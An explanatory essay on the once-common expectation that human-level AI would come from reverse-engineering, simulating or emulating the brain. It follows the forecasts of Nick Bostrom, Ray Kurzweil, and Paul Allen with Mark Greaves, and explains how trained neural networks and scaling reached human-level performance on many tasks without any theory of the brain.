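# The Expectation That General AI Required Reverse-Engineering the Brain, and How Scaling Overturned It

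## Ways of getting from the brain to a thinking machine

For a long time the human brain was the only known example of general intelligence, which raised the question of whether engineers would have to understand it before they could build another. From the 1990s to the early 2010s, many futurists, some neuroscientists and part of the early AI safety community (researchers concerned with the dangers of advanced AI) thought that human-level AI would come from understanding, simulating or copying the brain. By human-level AI they meant, roughly, a machine that can do virtually all the cognitive work a person can. Large programs trained on text and images reached human level first on many tasks, and their builders had no theory of the brain to work from.

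The US National Academy of Engineering backed this expectation in February 2008, when it made "Reverse-engineer the brain" one of its 14 grand challenges for the 21st century. Reverse-engineering the brain means learning its working principles well enough to build them into a machine. In its description of the challenge, which the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha (2008) reproduced in *Reverse-engineer the brain*, the academy noted that programs had mastered narrow skills such as chess while general-purpose AI remained elusive. It partly blamed designers for paying little attention to real brains, and compared them with the aeronautical engineers who approached flight without learning much from birds. Those engineers did build aircraft, so the comparison fits the academy's case poorly.

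### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that passes information to other cells, and BrainFacts' *The Neuron* (2012) describes it as the basic working unit of the brain. It sends electrical impulses along a fibre called the axon, which ends at synapses, where it makes contact with other neurons. There the neuron releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap to the next cell, according to the US neurology institute NINDS. Some of these messages excite the receiving neuron and others inhibit it. A neuron with twenty active neighbours may fire rapidly, slowly or not at all, depending on how many of them are exciting it. The human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* (2026).

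*The Human Connectome* (Sporns, Tononi and Kötter, 2005) proposed the word "connectome" for a full map of the connections in the human brain, and biologists now use it for other animals too. The first such map, from 1986, covers the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps a female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The largest whole-brain connectome to date, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Making it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with help from AI. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's.

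A map of the brain's connections falls short of a working model because the microscope images behind most connectomes show little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes working out a brain's function from its structure as one of the field's unsolved problems.

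### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results and passes on the total. In practice, it also applies a simple nonlinear function to the total first, but the example here leaves that out. For example, if an input of 2 passes through a connection of strength 3 and then one of strength 0.5, the output is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.

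Training is the process of changing the strengths until the outputs are good. Suppose the right answer was 5. A common measure of error is the square of the miss, here (3 − 5)² = 4. Backpropagation is the method that works out how to change each connection strength so as to reduce the error. It starts at the output and goes backwards through the chain, using the rules of calculus:

- for the second connection, the rate of change is 2 × (3 − 5) × 6 = −24, where 6 is the number that reached it;
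- for the first connection, it is 2 × (3 − 5) × 0.5 × 2 = −4.

Both rates are negative, so raising either strength lowers the error, and raising the second lowers it faster. If the program raises each strength by a hundredth of the size of its rate, the strengths become 3.04 and 0.74, the output rises to about 4.5, and the error drops from 4 to about 0.25. Real training repeats this step a huge number of times over many examples.

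Each adjustable number in a network is a parameter. The chain above has two, and large language models have billions. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a model might treat "unbroken" as "un" followed by "broken". A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The chain takes two multiplications, or 2 FLOP, to give an answer, so a computer that ran it a thousand times a second would run at 2,000 FLOP/s. Scaling laws are equations that predict how a model's error falls as its parameters, data or computation grow.

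Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, and training sets the connection strengths. Nobody has to know in advance what those strengths should be, or explain afterwards why they work. People who assume that a builder must first understand the thing to be built can easily overlook this possibility.

### Four projects that share a name

People who expected AI to come "from the brain" had at least four projects in mind, and often didn't distinguish between them. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford roadmap for copying brains, helps to separate them by distinguishing functional understanding from detail knowledge. Functional understanding means knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, while detail knowledge means knowing what that organisation is and how it responds to signals. In principle, a scientist could have complete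 detail knowledge of a brain and still not know how its parts produce intelligence.

Reverse-engineering in the strict sense means learning the brain's principles and rebuilding them in a machine, which requires understanding how the brain works. *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), an essay by the MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo on the MIT School of Science site, describes it as working backwards from measurements of a functioning system to models of how it works. A team taking this route has to find the brain's algorithms, such as how it recognises an object from an unfamiliar angle or picks out one voice at a crowded party. The team can then discard most of the biology, including the chemistry of synapses, and it doesn't matter whose brain they studied.

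DiCarlo's main evidence came from machine vision. Neuroscientists had discovered that many neurons in the visual system form a network of several layers, and had measured how those neurons respond to images. Engineers built artificial networks with a similar layout. Around 2012, once hardware allowed them to train such networks on millions of pictures, the networks suddenly rivalled people at several visual tasks. This is good evidence that a fact about the brain's layout was useful, but much weaker evidence that engineers need the brain's algorithms, because the networks' connection strengths were set by training rather than copied from a brain.

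A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some properties of brain tissue, such as the electrical activity of its neurons. A detailed simulation requires a great deal of biological knowledge, including the shapes of the neurons' branches, where signals arrive and how they combine, the proteins that let charged particles through the cell membrane, and the rules by which neurons extend and retract their branches during learning. A Scientific American article on the challenges of simulating a human brain described difficulties with every one of these. The builders do not need to know the brain's algorithms if, as they hope, intelligent behaviour emerges once the parts behave correctly. They also do not need to copy a particular individual's brain, because typical values for the species are enough.

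Researchers can choose how much of that biology to include. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models ranging from units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold to equations that track the opening and closing of ion channels. Adding detail creates difficulties because, as Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out, realistic models often have many free parameters that somebody has to set. A simulation could also have plausible parts and produce lifelike electrical activity without doing anything intelligent.

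Whole brain emulation means making a software copy of a particular brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined the procedure in The Conversation: preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices, image the slices with an array of microscopes, use software to trace the connections, add a mathematical model of each type of neuron, and run the result on a large enough computer. In his view, this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. The people making the copy would need all the relevant low-level facts about that brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but they wouldn't need to understand why it thinks.

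Sandberg and Bostrom qualified that last claim by writing that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to decide which data matter, and some grasp of higher-level phenomena to test whether a copy works. So emulation reduces the amount of neuroscience required, by a lot if its advocates are right, but still requires some.

An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation may reproduce only outward results or a few properties. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that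 there was none.

Neuromorphic AI, the fourth project, is AI built from partial knowledge of how the brain works, without copying any particular brain. (Neuromorphic hardware is a separate term for computer chips laid out to work like networks of neurons.) This project requires the least of all, since its builders need only enough hints to get a system running, not a brain scan or a complete theory. Bostrom observed in The Conversation that researchers already knew a few of the brain's principles: it is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it handles perception in a hierarchy. He thought that with perhaps a few more such principles, somebody might put together a working system that was not fully biologically realistic. He considered the low requirements a drawback, because the builders could succeed without properly understanding what they had made.

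The boundaries of neuromorphic AI are hard to define. Artificial neural networks take their name and basic idea from the brain. Yet Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who has long argued for brain-based AI, told The Register (2014) that the neurons in one well-known kind, the restricted Boltzmann machine used by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, were "not even close" to real ones. Today's language models count as neuromorphic if the term covers any program with neuron-like units, but the case for including them is much weaker if the design has to rest on findings about how brains compute.

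### The brain as blueprint and as benchmark

All four projects base at least part of the machine's design on knowledge of the brain. Researchers can also use the brain only as a benchmark, estimating how much computing it does or how much experience it needs in order to learn, and judging from that how large an AI will have to be.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron, in simplified form, takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s. For the whole mouse brain, that comes to around 100 trillion FLOP/s and one or two terabytes of memory. A single advanced AI chip can already calculate that fast, though its memory is several times too small. Even if it had enough memory, its owner would not know what program to run on it. Forecasters who use the brain as a benchmark accept this and expect the program to come from something else, usually training. Estimates of the human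 brain's computing power can therefore be useful even to people who think AI will need nothing more from neuroscience.

### How strong a claim "required" is

"AI requires an understanding of the brain" can mean several things, and they fail under different conditions. Taken at full strength, it means that there is no other way. Hawkins came close to this when he told The Register of his surprise and disappointment at how few people thought they needed to understand the brain to build intelligent machines. A single human-level AI built without that understanding would be enough to refute the claim. (His complaint also suggests that by 2014 he felt himself to be in a minority.)

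Others thought only that the brain was the most likely or the quickest route. The academy wrote, in a text Modha reproduced, that the secrets of living brains "may offer the best guide" to building artificial ones. DiCarlo called reverse-engineering "a faster and safer route" than engineering that ignores the brain. Success by other means is evidence against these claims but doesn't disprove them, because a less likely route can still succeed first, and money and talent affect which one does.

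A still weaker position treats the brain as one route among several. In The Conversation, Bostrom listed the brain routes alongside a mathematical approach from first principles and a brute-force approach using huge amounts of computation, and said nobody knew which would succeed first. The *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, an early piece of AI safety writing, likewise named whole brain emulation as one kind of digital intelligence, alongside "transparent" AI, whose code its programmers largely understand, and "opaque" AI, which its creators do not understand. The success of language models does not contradict such a list, but it can undermine plans that relied on the brain route.

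A forecast may also be definite about dates and vague about necessity, or the other way round, so each of the main cases has to answer for the claim its author actually made:

- 1997: Nick Bostrom's forecast that neuroscience would be far enough along by about 2012, with superintelligence to follow.
- 2005: Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, to which Paul Allen objected in 2011.
- 2005 and 2013: the launches of the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate brain tissue.
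- 2006 to 2013: polls that asked experts how and when human-level AI would arrive.
- 2008 and 2011: the Oxford roadmap for whole brain emulation, and a workshop on whether emulation should come before other AI.
- 2020: the biological anchors forecast, which used the brain as a benchmark.

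## Nick Bostrom's 1997 forecast: neuroscience by 2012, then superintelligence

*Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a mailing-list post from October of that year, announced a paper that would explain why Bostrom and others thought superintelligence might well arrive within 30 or 40 years. He finished a first version in December, and a journal published the paper in 1998. The paper is a useful test case because it lays out the route through neuroscience step by step, with numbers and dates that readers can now check.

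In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for superintelligence arriving in the first third of the 21st century. He defined it as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in almost every field, from science to social skills. Computers would match the brain's processing power, neuroscience would discover enough by 2012 to supply the software, and the resulting human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence.

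### Matching the brain's speed

To estimate the brain's processing power, Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the signals per second at each synapse and the bits in each signal:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, treating each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so carry the same signal. He took a lower figure, 10^14, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with robot vision programs.

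The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand because they assume different levels of knowledge on the programmer's part. The higher figure assumes simulating every neuron separately, while the lower one assumes efficient substitutes for groups of about 1,000 neurons. Nobody in 1997 knew how to write such substitutes for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and Bostrom conceded that they might become possible only after somebody had built a human-level AI. The lower hardware estimate therefore depended on progress in neuroscience.

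Bostrom used Moore's law to estimate the dates, reading it as a doubling of processor speed every 12 to 18 months. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^14 from there takes about six doublings, or six to nine years, and he gave the range as 2004 to 2008. He gave 2015 to 2024 for the upper figure. Those dates fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17, which is a little over 17 doublings away, better than the rounded 10^17, which is 16 away. He allowed up to ten more years for such machines to reach AI researchers.

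This part of the forecast held up very well. Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005. TOP500's ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, *June 2018* (2018), lists the American machine Summit at 122.3 petaflops, or about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is one doubling every 15 months since 1997, halfway between his two assumptions. The current leader, China's LineShine, runs at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is almost nine times even the unrounded estimate.

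### Why he thought little neuroscience would be enough

Software was the harder problem. Bostrom doubted that sceptics would be impressed by systems like CYC, an encyclopedia of facts and rules that a team had been entering by hand for over a decade. He preferred a machine that learned as a child does. Besides fast hardware, it would need sensory input, learning rules and a suitable initial structure.

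Bostrom thought sensory input would be easy to provide, since cameras, microphones and touch sensors already existed, and that robot limbs and a speaker would let the machine act on its surroundings. He also thought it plausible that the brain uses few learning rules, maybe two or three, and that science was close to knowing them.

He took the initial structure more seriously. If every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn wiring, engineers would have to discover and copy all of it. His reasons for doubting this make up the cortical uniformity argument:

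- The young cortex is flexible. Children often recover from damage to it because other areas take over. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille.
- The cortex looks much the same everywhere. Its layers, cell types and circuits are similar across regions and even across species.
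- Human intelligence evolved quickly, so evolution had little time to write much detailed content into the parts of the cortex that set people apart from other apes.

One objection is that whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than people but no abstract language. Bostrom replied that the difference might be due to a few basic settings, such as an inborn drive to learn abstract relationships.

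From all this he concluded that engineers might need very little information from neuroscience. His "wild guess" was that getting it would take "something like fifteen years", or until 2012. By then, he predicted, researchers would understand enough of the brain's basic principles to build them into a computer, a limited form of reverse-engineering that required neither a complete understanding of the brain nor a biologically realistic model.

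Bostrom supported his neuroscience forecast by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982 and that better electrodes, scanners and drugs were on the way. But unlike his hardware forecast, it had no measurable quantity, no target and no trend connecting the two. Nobody could say what fraction of the needed principles researchers had already found. At best, the uniformity argument shows that the brain's recipe is short, but a short recipe can still take a very long time to discover.

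Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow quickly once human-level AI existed. AIs would help build better AIs, and faster chips alone would speed up their thinking. A new AI could also copy an expert AI's connection strengths and match its skill immediately, without training. Developers now do this whenever they run many copies of a trained model.

### How flexible the cortex is

Later neuroscience has weakened the first part of the uniformity argument. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) re-examined the classic experiments, including those on ferrets and Braille readers, and concluded that the cortex cannot take on just any function, even early in life. In their view, an injured or deprived brain strengthens abilities that the surviving tissue already had.

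The ferrets are the hardest case for Makin and Krakauer. The rerouted auditory cortex developed a map of visual orientations much like the one in normal visual cortex, and animals trained to tell lights from sounds mostly stopped detecting the lights when experimenters destroyed that cortex. But detecting a light is a simple task, and Makin and Krakauer argue that auditory cortex could do it with the processing it normally applies to sound. The ferrets' vision was also poorer than normal, according to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*. Most babies who have a stroke around birth grow up with lasting disabilities. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but the matching areas on the right take part in language in healthy people too.

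This evidence counts more against the idea that any patch of cortex can learn anything than against the idea that different patches run similar algorithms. The original ferret researchers suggested that the primary sensory areas perform much the same operations on whatever input they receive, and Makin and Krakauer accept something close to that. A small set of shared algorithms therefore remains plausible, but Bostrom's hope that engineers copying the brain could largely ignore its inborn layout looks doubtful.

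### Backpropagation and Hebb's rule

Bostrom acknowledged that most practical neural networks in 1997 already learned by some form of backpropagation, but he saw two obstacles to taking it further. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and training time rose dramatically beyond that size. It also needed a teacher to supply the error for every output unit, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside specialised tasks.

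Bostrom had more hope for Hebbian learning, often summed up as "neurons that fire together, wire together". In its simplest form, the rule changes each connection in proportion to the activity at one end multiplied by the activity at the other. In the two-connection chain from the previous section, the activities are 2, 6 and 3, so Hebb's rule raises the two connections in proportion to 2 × 6 = 12 and 6 × 3 = 18. The rule doesn't use the right answer. If that answer were 1, backpropagation would lower both strengths, but Hebb's rule would still raise them.

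The rule therefore needs no teacher, and the change in each connection depends only on the two units it joins. For that reason, Bostrom called Hebbian learning "perfectly scaleable" in the first version of the paper (1997). In the later text he said only that it might scale better than backpropagation. He added that it would probably need to be supplemented by learning by reward, and perhaps by undiscovered rules.

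Bostrom's doubts about backpropagation were mainstream. Hinton, who helped develop the method, wrote in his 1989 survey *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that it was inadequate in its current form for larger tasks. He estimated that training time grew roughly as the cube of the number of connections, because the time for one pass through the network, the number of training examples needed and the number of updates to the connections each grew in proportion to it. A network ten times larger would therefore take about a thousand times longer to train. A 2007 tutorial slide, *What is wrong with back-propagation?*, still listed slow training and the need for labelled data among the method's faults.

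Hinton's breakdown also exposes a weakness in the case for Hebb's rule. A single pass of backpropagation takes computation proportional to N, as does a single round of Hebbian updates. The problem was the number of passes a network needed to learn the task, and Hebbian learning would not necessarily need fewer. The cubic growth did not stop researchers from training large networks. Today's large language models go through most of their training text only once or a few times, which largely removes one of the three factors behind that growth, and faster hardware supplied the computation for the other two.

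The lack of a teacher was an even smaller problem, and a solution had already been published. Hinton had pointed out in 1989 that a network can take part of a sequence as its input and the next item as the right answer, so the correct answers come from the data. Language models learn from text this way, so nobody has to label it.

Learning rules closer to the brain's have fallen behind backpropagation on harder tasks. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, including Hinton, tested several such rules, though not Hebb's, in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018). Many recognised handwritten digits well, but they did significantly worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

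In *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Hebbian learning with backpropagation on the same network. The purely Hebbian method classified 26% of ImageNet images correctly, against 59% for backpropagation. Their own hybrid reached 54%. It uses backpropagation to determine whether each connection's weight should go up or down, and a Hebbian rule to determine by how much. The Hebbian rule contributes, since accuracy on an easier set of images fell when they removed it, but the hybrid still depends on backpropagation, the method it was meant to replace. Researchers are still looking for a rule that works without backpropagation, most recently in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026).

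Bostrom expected Hebbian learning to need supplements, so a poor score for pure Hebbian learning does not refute him. But the supplements did not arrive by 2012, and the vision networks that broke through around that year learned by backpropagation.

### The postscripts and a fair verdict

Bostrom added four postscripts between 1998 and 2008. He reported in 2000 that hardware was running slightly ahead of schedule and that software progress was harder to quantify. In 2005 he welcomed the newly launched Blue Brain Project, which he hoped would give hard evidence for an upper limit on the computing power human intelligence needs. He also noted rapid progress in neuroscience but no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He did not return to the fifteen-year guess or to backpropagation in any of the postscripts.

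In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom corrected a common reading of the paper. He had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, but he had not meant to deny that there was also a case against. All things considered, he gave it a probability below 50%. The paper is therefore weak evidence that he was overconfident about superintelligence, and 2033 has not yet come. His guess about neuroscience, which he had labelled a wild one, was wrong.

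Bostrom described copying the brain's basic principles as one of several approaches to the software, though it was the only one he worked out in detail. He was right that a general learner with little built-in knowledge could learn a great deal from rich input, although the input that mattered most was text rather than input from the cameras and robot limbs he had in mind. He mistakenly expected the learning rule to come from neuroscience.

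Bostrom loosened the forecast in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000). He again proposed working out how the brain learns and copying it, and added whole brain emulation as a second option. This time he gave no date for the neuroscience and asked readers only to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years. He also allowed that there might be faster ways "that we have not yet thought of". The faster way that emerged relied on backpropagation, which he had considered and set aside in 1997.

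## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 forecast and Paul Allen's objection

Bostrom called his date for the neuroscience a wild guess. Ray Kurzweil, who had built early text scanners and speech recognition systems, also expected brain science to supply the software for human-level AI, but he thought he could predict the date by extrapolating a trend. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people who questioned it by text could not tell it from a human. He has kept that date, although the approach to building such a machine has changed.

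### Brain science on an exponential curve

Kurzweil's forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) started from brain scanning, whose resolution and bandwidth he said were doubling every year. He wrote that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and predicted that within two decades they would understand in detail how all of them worked. He expected supercomputers to be fast enough to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, he predicted, and a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

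The software half of Kurzweil's forecast depended on understanding the brain. In an earlier talk, *The Singularity*, he said that many people accepted his hardware forecast but doubted that anyone would know what to run, and that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He answered that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too. He expected engineers to extract the brain's principles and run them on faster machines, which is reverse-engineering in the strict sense.

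In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil proposed what the central principle might be. He told O'Keefe, in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), that the whole neocortex, which he held responsible for thinking, runs a single algorithm. In his account, the neocortex consists of some 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy, so that some might recognise the strokes of a letter and others the letter or the word. This claim is related to Bostrom's cortical uniformity argument but is bolder.

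Kurzweil defended the curve with precedents such as the sequencing of the human genome. He wrote that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, so finishing within fifteen years seemed absurd to many of them. But if the yearly output doubles, the total after n years is 2^n − 1 ten-thousandths, which passes the whole genome in the fourteenth year.

This arithmetic works because the genome has a known length. Kurzweil's forecast for brain science, like Bostrom's, had no known total to measure progress against. He had a trend for the resolution of brain scanners, but doubling the resolution does not double researchers' understanding of the brain.

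### What the size of the genome shows

Kurzweil was also optimistic because he thought the brain's inborn design could not be very large. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, for a total of roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. If half of that concerns the brain, the design takes up 25 million bytes, which he equated with a million lines of code. He gave other figures for the compressed genome elsewhere, including 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and a range of 30 to 100 million.

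In August 2010, news reports of a talk gave the impression that Kurzweil planned to derive the brain from the genome within a decade. (Henry Markram, the head of the Blue Brain Project, was in fact promising a simulated human brain on that timescale.) The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the genome contains molecular tools rather than the brain's design, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. Biologists could not tell what it does from its sequence and had to find out by altering one protein and measuring the effect on others.

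Kurzweil answered in an open letter. He wrote that he had predicted reverse-engineering the brain would take two decades, not one, and that the genome argument was "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". Scientists would study brains directly, and the genome only limited how much design they would have to find. This answers much of Myers's first attack, because a team that scans a finished brain does not have to predict how it grew. But two decades from 2010 is 2030, a year later than his forecast date for the AI.

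Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, then rejected the limit. He argued that you can't learn how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on a processor by counting its transistors, and that development similarly adds information that was never in the genome.

Kurzweil had already granted part of this. He estimated that a list of the adult brain's connections would be about a million times larger than the genome, and he thought the genome specified processes that start from partly random wiring and then organise it. His limit therefore applies to a newborn's learning machinery, whereas Myers's comparison with software fits what an adult has learned. Even for the newborn, the genome is an incomplete description, because cells have to read it and chemistry folds the proteins without the genome having to specify how. A programmer might have to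 write code for some of that work or find a substitute.

Even if the limit is right, it guarantees only that the correct design is among the 2^200,000,000 candidates that are 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, long. It doesn't help anyone identify which one. A common kind of encryption key is only 32 bytes long, yet nobody can find one by guessing, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the brain's design. Neuroscientists do better than guess because each experiment rules out some candidates, but the date they finish depends on how quickly experiments do this, not on the size of the genome.

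The argument does serve the more modest purpose Kurzweil gave in his letter, which was to answer some theorists' claim that software to match the brain would need trillions of lines of code. If a small genome can set up a system that learns the rest, programmers may not need to write the rest either. Language models support this point, since a fairly short training program produces billions of parameters from data.

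### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's extrapolation in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They disputed his date of 2045 for the singularity, when he expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence enormously. Like him, they thought faster hardware was not enough. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three possible sources they saw for the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045.

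They argued that what they called the complexity brake slows progress in understanding the brain. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder. "Understanding the neural structure of the human brain is getting harder", they wrote in a passage that The Dish reproduced in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They added that big discoveries, such as the discovery that the brain can rewire itself, come at irregular intervals.

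They thought copying a brain would run into the same difficulty. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. Somebody copying a brain from scans would likewise need to know how each part behaves. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated the bird analogy.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil's replies to earlier critics, reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, addressed complexity. He held that a brain region is often simpler to model than the neurons inside it, and that researchers already had effective models of several dozen regions. The first point is sound in principle, since an engineer can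 model a pump without modelling its atoms. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because the examples in his book included the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the auditory regions. Researchers can learn little about how people reason or plan from successful models of those regions.

AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had not given enough support for their claims about slow progress either, and that settling the question would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI. Allen and Greaves have been closer to right about the neuroscience so far. Kurzweil's two decades ended in 2025 without a detailed understanding of every brain region, and the largest whole-brain connectome is still that of a fly.

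Allen and Greaves's conclusion about AI also assumed, as Kurzweil largely did, that the date depended on progress in brain science. According to a passage collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they held that nobody could write the necessary software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They considered building an equivalent from scratch, but judged that AI research was far from doing it, was not speeding up exponentially and also faced the complexity brake.

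The writer Lincoln Cannon rejected the assumption within days in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind, however, so his approach still relied on the brain.

### How the forecast outlived its route

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, liked *How to Create a Mind* and hired Kurzweil to develop its ideas at the company. Kurzweil said in *Future of Intelligence*, a talk he gave at MIT in about 2018, that the brain does not use backpropagation. He thought each module of the neocortex worked more like a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for learning sequences that he had used for speech recognition in the 1980s. His team at Google still trained its modules with backpropagation, reasoning that "we can use backpropagation, we might as well use it". Part of the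 system they built suggested replies to emails in Gmail.

Kurzweil still wanted to base the hierarchy on the brain. Google had billions of examples of language, but nobody had annotated them, and any annotations would be more language that the machine could not understand. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem and concluded that a hierarchical structure was needed. Language models avoid the problem because next-token prediction needs no annotations. Their designers also did not have to build in a hierarchy of pattern recognisers modelled on the neocortex.

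Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, credits the recent breakthroughs to connectionism, the neural-network approach to AI. He writes that one of its main advantages is that it "allows you to solve problems without understanding them". In 1964 the network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would overcome the limits of early networks, but researchers largely neglected the approach until the mid-2010s, when computing became cheap enough. Kurzweil compares it to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which could not work until lighter and stronger materials were developed.

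Kurzweil's explanation of why hand-written rules failed is close to Allen and Greaves's argument. He says that programs built from such rules hit a "complexity ceiling". A set of n rules has 2^n − 1 possible combinations, or 1,023 for ten rules, and any combination might go wrong, so past some point each repair tends to cause more than one new fault. This is a complexity brake on software that people have to understand as they write it. Training avoids this problem because nobody has to work out how billions of connection strengths interact before changing them. Allen and Greaves had assumed that the brake would apply to any AI built from scratch.

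Kurzweil still links AI to neuroscience. He describes deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, and a reviewer for the Cato Institute took him to mean that connectionism is based on the neocortex's structure. Yet he also writes that researchers devised the method before they understood in detail how biological networks are organised. On that account, the brain was a source of inspiration, a much smaller role than it had in the 2005 plan.

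Kurzweil kept his forecast at 2029. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took an interview to mean that Kurzweil had moved the date to perhaps 2032, Kurzweil corrected him in an email that Marcus (2024) published that June. Kurzweil wrote that he had neither revised nor redefined his forecast of AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can" by 2029, although matching the best poets might take longer. He still held to about 2029 in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on itmania.hu.

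### Right date, wrong route

Any credit for the forecast is provisional because 2029 has not arrived, and it also depends on the test. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation, while in 2024 he spoke of a machine that could perform any cognitive task. He considers the two equivalent if the Turing test is strict enough, because passing it would require the full range of human intelligence, but a judge using a looser version could declare success much earlier.

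Still, Kurzweil's forecast looks far more plausible than it once did. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029. However, those forecasters were reacting to trained networks, so their agreement supports his date but not the reasons he gave for it in 2005.

How much credit Kurzweil deserves depends on his reasons for the forecast. If it rested on brain science, it was lucky. He deserves more credit if it rested on Moore's law, which was the key to his case according to a 2005 review that the economist John Quiggin reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). Cheap computing helps anyone who wants to build a thinking machine, whether by modelling brain regions or by training networks on text, so a forecaster who is right about hardware but wrong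 about software can still come close to the right year. Kurzweil's hardware forecast was good, though not perfect. In 2005 he predicted that computing power would double about every year, which would multiply it by about 262,000 over 18 years. By his own later figures, the amount of computing a dollar bought grew about 11,200-fold over that period, doubling every 16 months.

In the 1980s, Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050. He then settled on 2029 and kept that date even as neuroscience fell behind his expectations and backpropagation replaced his own theory of the neocortex. Perhaps the date held up because computing power mattered most, or perhaps he would have kept it whatever he learned about how AI would be built. Even if the date proves accurate, that alone would not show which explanation is right.

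Allen and Greaves correctly expected brain science to be slow, but they were wrong to treat that as a strong reason to expect slow progress in AI, even though their own deadline of 2045 is a long way off. Kurzweil was probably the better guide in 2011 to how soon people should prepare for human-level AI. Neither side was much help in deciding which research would produce it, since Kurzweil pointed to brain scanners and Allen and Greaves expected little from building AI from scratch.

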